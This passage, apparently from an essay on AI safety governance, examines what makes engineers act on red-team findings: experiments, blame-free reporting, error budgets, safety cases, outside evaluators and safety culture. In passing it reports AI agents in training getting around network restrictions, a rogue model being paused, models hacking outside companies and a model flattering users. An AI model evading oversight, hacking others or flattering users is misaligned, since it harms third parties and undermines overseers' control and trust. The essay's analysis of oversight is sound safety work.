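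Bargaining power fits the lack-of-authority explanation better. Most of the engineers in interview studies, including the Manchester one, said they had noticed a problem and couldn't get it fixed. If many people share these concerns but few have any power, those hardest to replace should speak up first, while an ordinary engineer might have the same worries as a star researcher and keep them to herself. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

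But OpenAI's employees also had strong bargaining power in 2023, and they used it to bring back their chief executive. Bargaining power doesn't explain what staff want, though it helps explain why they get it. By 2026 researchers had seen much more capable models and several serious incidents, which could have changed their minds. Identity may have contributed too. Curi writes that many of the companies began as idealistic research labs with scientific cultures that valued openness, so a researcher who thinks of herself as a scientist may see speaking out as part of the job.

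Journalists are also more likely to notice one famous researcher who criticises an employer than fifty equally well-paid colleagues who say nothing. To find out whether pay suppresses dissent, someone would have to count both the critics and those who stay silent, and know what each person stood to lose. The companies keep that last information private.

Competition is easier to study because engineers don't choose when their rivals release models. A company could compare similar red-team findings from the past two years that arrived just before and just after a rival's launch. If competition matters, engineers should have delayed fewer releases in the weeks after a launch, whereas the timing should make no difference if only identity matters.

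### An experiment with AI engineers

A randomised experiment could test several of these explanations at once. A few weeks before the experiment, researchers would ask engineers from several AI companies how strongly they identify with their employer and with people who build things. In the experiment, each engineer would read about a model due for release, estimate the chance that it has a serious fault, and then read a red-team report of eleven failures in forty tries.

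The finding would be the same for everyone, but the researchers would randomly vary four other things:

- **Author.** The report comes either from a member of the engineer's own product team or from an outside tester. Both have the same stated record of false alarms, so that engineers have no good reason to trust one more than the other.
- **Argument.** A strong version includes the forty requests and explains how the testers chose them. A weak version gives only the total and doesn't mention which version of the model they tested.
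- **Stake.** Half the engineers earn a $200 bonus if they approve the release, and the others receive $200 whatever they decide.
- **Authority.** Half have the final say, and the others only advise a director.

Before the experiment, the researchers would try 4,000 similar requests on the model to measure its true failure rate. Engineers would privately estimate this rate, with a reward for accuracy, so that their answers showed what they believed. They would separately recommend whether to delay the release, which would show what they were willing to do about it.

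If identity matters, engineers should give lower estimates when the report comes from an outsider, and the gap should be wider among those who identify strongly as builders. Esposo and colleagues' results suggest that a strong argument would help an insider more than an outsider. If pay matters, the bonus should make engineers less willing to recommend a delay, regardless of who wrote the report. If the bonus changes their recommendations but not their estimates, they know about the fault and are willing to release the model anyway. If the main problem is lack of authority, all the groups should believe the report about equally, but engineers who only advise should recommend a delay less often because they expect the director to ignore them.

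If engineers discount an outsider's report more than an insider's, that wouldn't prove that identity was responsible. Thürmer and McCrea found that even bystanders object to criticism from outside a group, so the experiment should include some of the companies' accountants. If the accountants discount the outsider's report as much as the engineers do, the cause is probably a general rule about who may criticise whom. As in the lawsuit experiment, the researchers could also wait until some engineers have read the report before telling them that they will have to defend the release. That would show how much of the bias comes from the role.

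The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 50% of engineers recommend a delay when the report comes from an insider and 40% when it comes from an outsider. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the number needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

That is about 770 engineers in total. The more important question is whether the gap is wider among people who identify strongly as builders. Detecting a ten-point difference between their gap and everyone else's would take about four times as many people, or roughly 3,100. Showing each engineer several reports would reduce this number, but some might then guess the study's purpose.

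Even a large experiment couldn't reproduce the pressure of a real release, because participants wouldn't have spent five months on the model and a $200 bonus is trivial next to shares worth millions. An AI company could get closer by removing the authors' names from a randomly chosen half of its real red-team reports and comparing how often engineers fix the faults in each half. This would need no questionnaire or invented model. Engineers might sometimes recognise a tester's style, though, and some would want to ask the author questions, so the company would need someone to pass on messages without naming the author.

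## What makes engineers more likely to act on a safety finding?

Engineers are probably most likely to act on a safety finding when their company has decided beforehand which results will stop a release and has given someone the power to stop it. The evidence for this comes from accidents, practice in other industries and what went wrong at OpenAI, because there are hardly any experiments on AI engineers. The more popular remedies make it easier to raise a problem, which would help someone like Rodney Rocha, who never sent his email about Columbia, more than someone like Roger Boisjoly, who argued against launching Challenger and was overruled.

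### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson of Harvard popularized the idea with a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, such as discussing errors and asking for feedback, and tended to perform better.

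On such a team, the engineer whose release is scheduled for Thursday could say in the morning meeting that she thinks the red team is right, and nobody would call her difficult.

*Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies published since 2006. Psychological safety was mostly associated with higher productivity, better software, more innovation and more satisfied teams. Researchers had suggested many ways to increase it, but there was little evidence that these work or that the effects last. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from disasters outside AI, adds that researchers have measured productivity and profit more often than safety.

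The link between team members feeling safe and better software is encouraging, since a filter that fails on eleven of forty requests is a quality problem. But good software may instead make team members feel safe, because there are few mistakes to blame anyone for.

Psychological safety within an engineering team also does little to make the team accept findings from outside testers. The engineers could all feel free to speak and still agree that the red team is exaggerating.

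### Reporting without blame

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. Pilots therefore have a reason to report, and the industry learns about dangers that nobody else saw.

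Some AI companies have made similar promises to their staff. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger commitment at Anthropic, where staff can anonymously report violations of the company's safety policy to a senior officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to take complaints about that officer to the board.

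In both companies, though, insiders judge the reports, whereas American pilots send theirs to NASA, which neither employs nor punishes them. Anonymity may also protect AI staff less than it protects pilots, because if only five people saw a test result, their manager can probably guess who reported it.

The number of reports is a poor measure of success. In earlier hospital research, Edmondson found that better-led nursing teams reported more medication errors, apparently because the nurses were more willing to admit them. A manager who is offered a bonus for reducing incidents could earn it by discouraging people from reporting them.

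A company can use blame-free reporting and still follow Allinson's view that named people should answer for decisions such as the Challenger launch. It can protect the engineer who reports a mistake and hold a manager responsible for what happens to the report.

### Who delivers the finding

People take criticism better from members of their own group, so a company could ask a product engineer to present the red team's results. However, she may soften the message because she shares the team's deadline.

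A messenger who is only playing a part may also be unconvincing. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told one member of a group to be the devil's advocate. The dissent had limited effect when it was insincere or the others saw it as a formality. Kroll and colleagues argue that a critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. The best messenger may therefore be an engineer who has run the forty requests herself and now believes the report.

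Another method is the premortem, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which the whole team imagines that the project has already failed and lists possible reasons. Someone with a private doubt can then mention it without seeming disloyal. The exercise resembles the one in the lawsuit experiment, where students who listed the weaknesses of their own case were more likely to settle. A premortem can't reveal a failure that nobody on the team can imagine, which is one reason to have a red team as well.

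### Inside the product team or apart from it

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, and a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologized for repeating the claim in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

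The two accounts differ less than they seem to. According to a note added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) after the denial, nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams are responsible for particular risks. The disagreement is partly about whether people spread across teams still count as a team.

There is a good argument for spreading safety specialists across engineering teams. TNW points out that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". A specialist who works beside the engineers sees problems earlier, and the engineers may come to think of her as one of them.

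The argument against this is that nobody may have a complete view, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. Specialists may also start to think like the team they are supposed to check. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers favoured their client even when paid a flat fee. In a survey, many of the Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA reported undue pressure.

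A company can seat specialists with one team and have them report to another. A biologist could spend every day with the product engineers while the head of safety sets her pay and reads her warnings. OpenAI's statement describes a reporting line like this, but doesn't explain what happens when Jain and a product leader disagree.

### Power to stop a launch

OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. This is some evidence that formal authority makes a difference, though a board member risks much less than an engineer by asking for a delay.

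Kroll and colleagues think what matters most is whether the organisation has agreed in advance to treat a concern as decisive, so that people don't have to argue about it each time. Their best example is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Its main tool is the error budget. Suppose a company decides that a service must work 99.9% of the time. The permitted failure in a 30-day month is:

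30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

The product team can launch new features as long as the service has failed for less than 43 minutes that month. Once failures pass that limit, the team stops launching and works on reliability. Leaders can usually override the rule, but they then have to explain why in a written review.

An AI company could similarly agree, before testing begins, not to release a model whose filter fails on more than two of forty requests. With eleven failures, the company would know on Tuesday that it couldn't release the model. The engineer wouldn't have to ask for two weeks as a favour, and her manager's opinion of the testers would matter much less.

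This may work less well for safety than for reliability. An outage immediately costs the company money, so its leaders have a selfish reason to keep the rule, whereas harm to strangers may cost it nothing. Kroll and colleagues accept this, and say that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example regulators.

Managers can also change a rule they dislike. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds helped start the run that destroyed the bank.

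A numerical limit doesn't help with problems nobody has measured. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users would have passed such a limit, because the testers who felt uneasy about it had no number to report.

People need to be able to use their authority quickly. When agents in training at OpenAI got around their network restrictions on 20 September 2026, monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has since described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That removes a technical delay, but someone still has to give the order. OpenAI also stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so in that case stopping the job doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty or courage.

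### Reviews and safety cases

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Staff use carries its own risks, because the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, but it can also reveal faults that tests miss. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that, by monitoring staff use, OpenAI discovered the misbehaviour of the long-running model it paused.

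OpenAI has also begun to develop safety cases, which set out why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

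A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. At Thiokol, Robert Lund felt he had to prove the motor would fail. With a proper safety case, supporters of the launch would have had to show that the O-rings would seal at 26°F, and they had no data from any flight that cold.

The people who write a safety case usually want approval, and having a side to argue changes how they read evidence. Kroll and colleagues suggest that companies assign other people to challenge the claims and judge the dispute. Without these reviewers, an engineer could write a convincing case for a faulty model and sincerely believe it.

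### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have no launch date to meet and no shares in the company, so they have less reason to play down a problem. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards on site (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The published protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publishing results. A month before the announcement, OpenAI had dismissed researchers who said it had objected to their contacts with outside safety groups. Clear rules should make it safer for staff to help evaluators.

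Engineers may be slower to believe outside evaluators, however good their arguments. Working on site could help if engineers come to trust the evaluators' motives, but evaluators who make friends at the company may also criticize it more gently. Even on site, they depend on the company for access.

By the end of 2025, none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but these checked whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

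### What companies have committed to

Stelling and her colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Several of the criteria correspond to the remedies above:

| Commitment | Companies scoring 10% or lower | Highest score |
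|---|---|---|
| Clear rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 2 | 75% (six companies) |
| People who can challenge management | 7 | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | 8 | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Risk culture in daily work | 8 | 75% (NVIDIA) |
| Internal audit | 9 | 50% (Microsoft) |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 9 | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| No interference with outside findings | 12 | 0% |

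Anthropic and G42 scored 90% on protection for employees who speak up, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but did not promise in its framework to protect people from retaliation.

Most companies had therefore written down how they would make a decision, but few had promised anyone the independence to question it. They could improve without inventing much, since a company that copied the best governance commitment from each of its rivals would score 75% on governance, compared with the median of 20%.

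The scores are based on what companies write, not what they do. xAI got 50% for risk culture partly because it said it might survey its employees about future developments in AI. OpenAI got 90% for its advisory group and 75% for reporting risks to senior managers, yet within months its managers were responding to rogue models without knowing what colleagues had already found. A company whose document lacks detail could also have better habits than its score suggests.

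Companies also change these documents. xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" share information with outside testers. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained why at length. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, so its 2025 scores no longer cover everything it has promised.

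### Can a company install a safety culture?

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, doubts that companies can create a safety culture on purpose. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), she distinguishes three ways of talking about culture. The first treats it as a set of attitudes that cause safe or unsafe behaviour, and the second as something managers can engineer. Silbey prefers the third, in which culture emerges from what people do every day and can't be fully predicted or controlled. She objects that the first two put responsibility on the workers with the lowest status and ignore differences in power.

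Kroll and colleagues take up her warning that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. A company might think it has finished the job once it has run a workshop on speaking up, appointed an official critic and required a form for each release. These steps change very little if the head of product can still ignore the critic.

A favourable safety survey can be misleading. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared a favourable 2003 survey of safety culture on the Norwegian oil platform Snorre Alpha with two investigations of an accident there in 2004. The operator, Statoil, had lost control of a well, and gas surrounded the platform but didn't catch fire. Most of the crew left by helicopter, and about 35 people stayed and brought the well under control, breaking several safety rules to do so. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame a culture in which safety-critical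 work had become tied to business performance.

We can't tell from one platform how often surveys mislead, and investigators who know that an accident happened will look for a bad culture. Still, the workers may have answered the survey honestly. From Vaughan's work on NASA, we would expect nobody to report a risky practice as a problem once everyone sees it as normal.

Fixing the culture afterwards is also hard. When Statoil had another serious well incident in 2010, on the Gullfaks C platform, part of the research institute IRIS's task was to find out why the measures taken after Snorre Alpha hadn't had the desired effect. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes a similar problem at Norway's rail administration. It put a lot of effort into improvements after a poor assessment in 2010, but the same organisational weaknesses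 they were meant to fix seemed to hamper them. Rolfsen also found that questionnaires had to be supplemented with interviews.

Some evidence from Norway points the other way. Norwegian law requires oil companies to have a sound culture of health, safety and environment. *Regulating the Intangible* argues that this requirement helped, even though it sounds impossible to enforce, because it gave regulators and companies a way to discuss informal problems that no technical rule covered. Talking about culture can therefore be useful even if nobody can create one on demand, as long as people don't stop talking about it when a survey score is high.

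### Should safety be part of being a builder?

The example of site reliability engineers suggests that builders can take pride in safety. They write software like other engineers, but they also try to make it acceptable to delay a launch when a service has failed too often. Kroll and colleagues credit this outlook with much of the reliability of large technology platforms. Their account draws heavily on a textbook by people who helped create the discipline at Google, so it may be flattering.

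Engineers may also accept safety work more readily if it looks like engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis, an established method, a team lists how each part of a system could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. A filter failure that scored 8, 6 and 5 would get 240, and the team would deal with it before anything that scored 100. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, showed this method and another to 30 practitioners at six companies. The practitioners thought such methods could give their work useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Only two of the 30 were engineers, though, so the study can't show whether builders would welcome these methods.

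Making safety a source of pride also carries a risk. Rösler's work suggests that people may resent criticism of their group's morality more than criticism of its competence. An engineer who thinks of her team as good at building might accept a report that a filter is broken, but she could take the same report as an insult if she thinks of her team as the responsible one.

Pride in safety could also make a team less watchful. NASA put up posters urging people to speak up, but investigators still found its managers and engineers overconfident. Anthropic has a strong reputation for caring about safety and the highest score of the twelve companies, but its staff didn't notice at first when its models hacked outside companies. These cases show that a group can value safety and still miss a danger, but they don't show that pride caused the lapses.

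Whether engineers act on a safety finding probably depends a lot on what their group admires. A red-team report gives the team something to be proud of if they admire people who find faults, but it hurts their pride if they admire having a safe product.

A company could test what makes its engineers act on a safety finding by watching how they respond to one. Some operators of online services already practise chaos engineering, in which they deliberately cause failures to see whether the service and its staff can cope. An AI company could secretly weaken a filter in a test version of a model, then record how long the team takes to notice, whom it tells and whether anyone delays the release. It would have to run these drills sparingly, because engineers who expect them may mistake a real alert for a drill.
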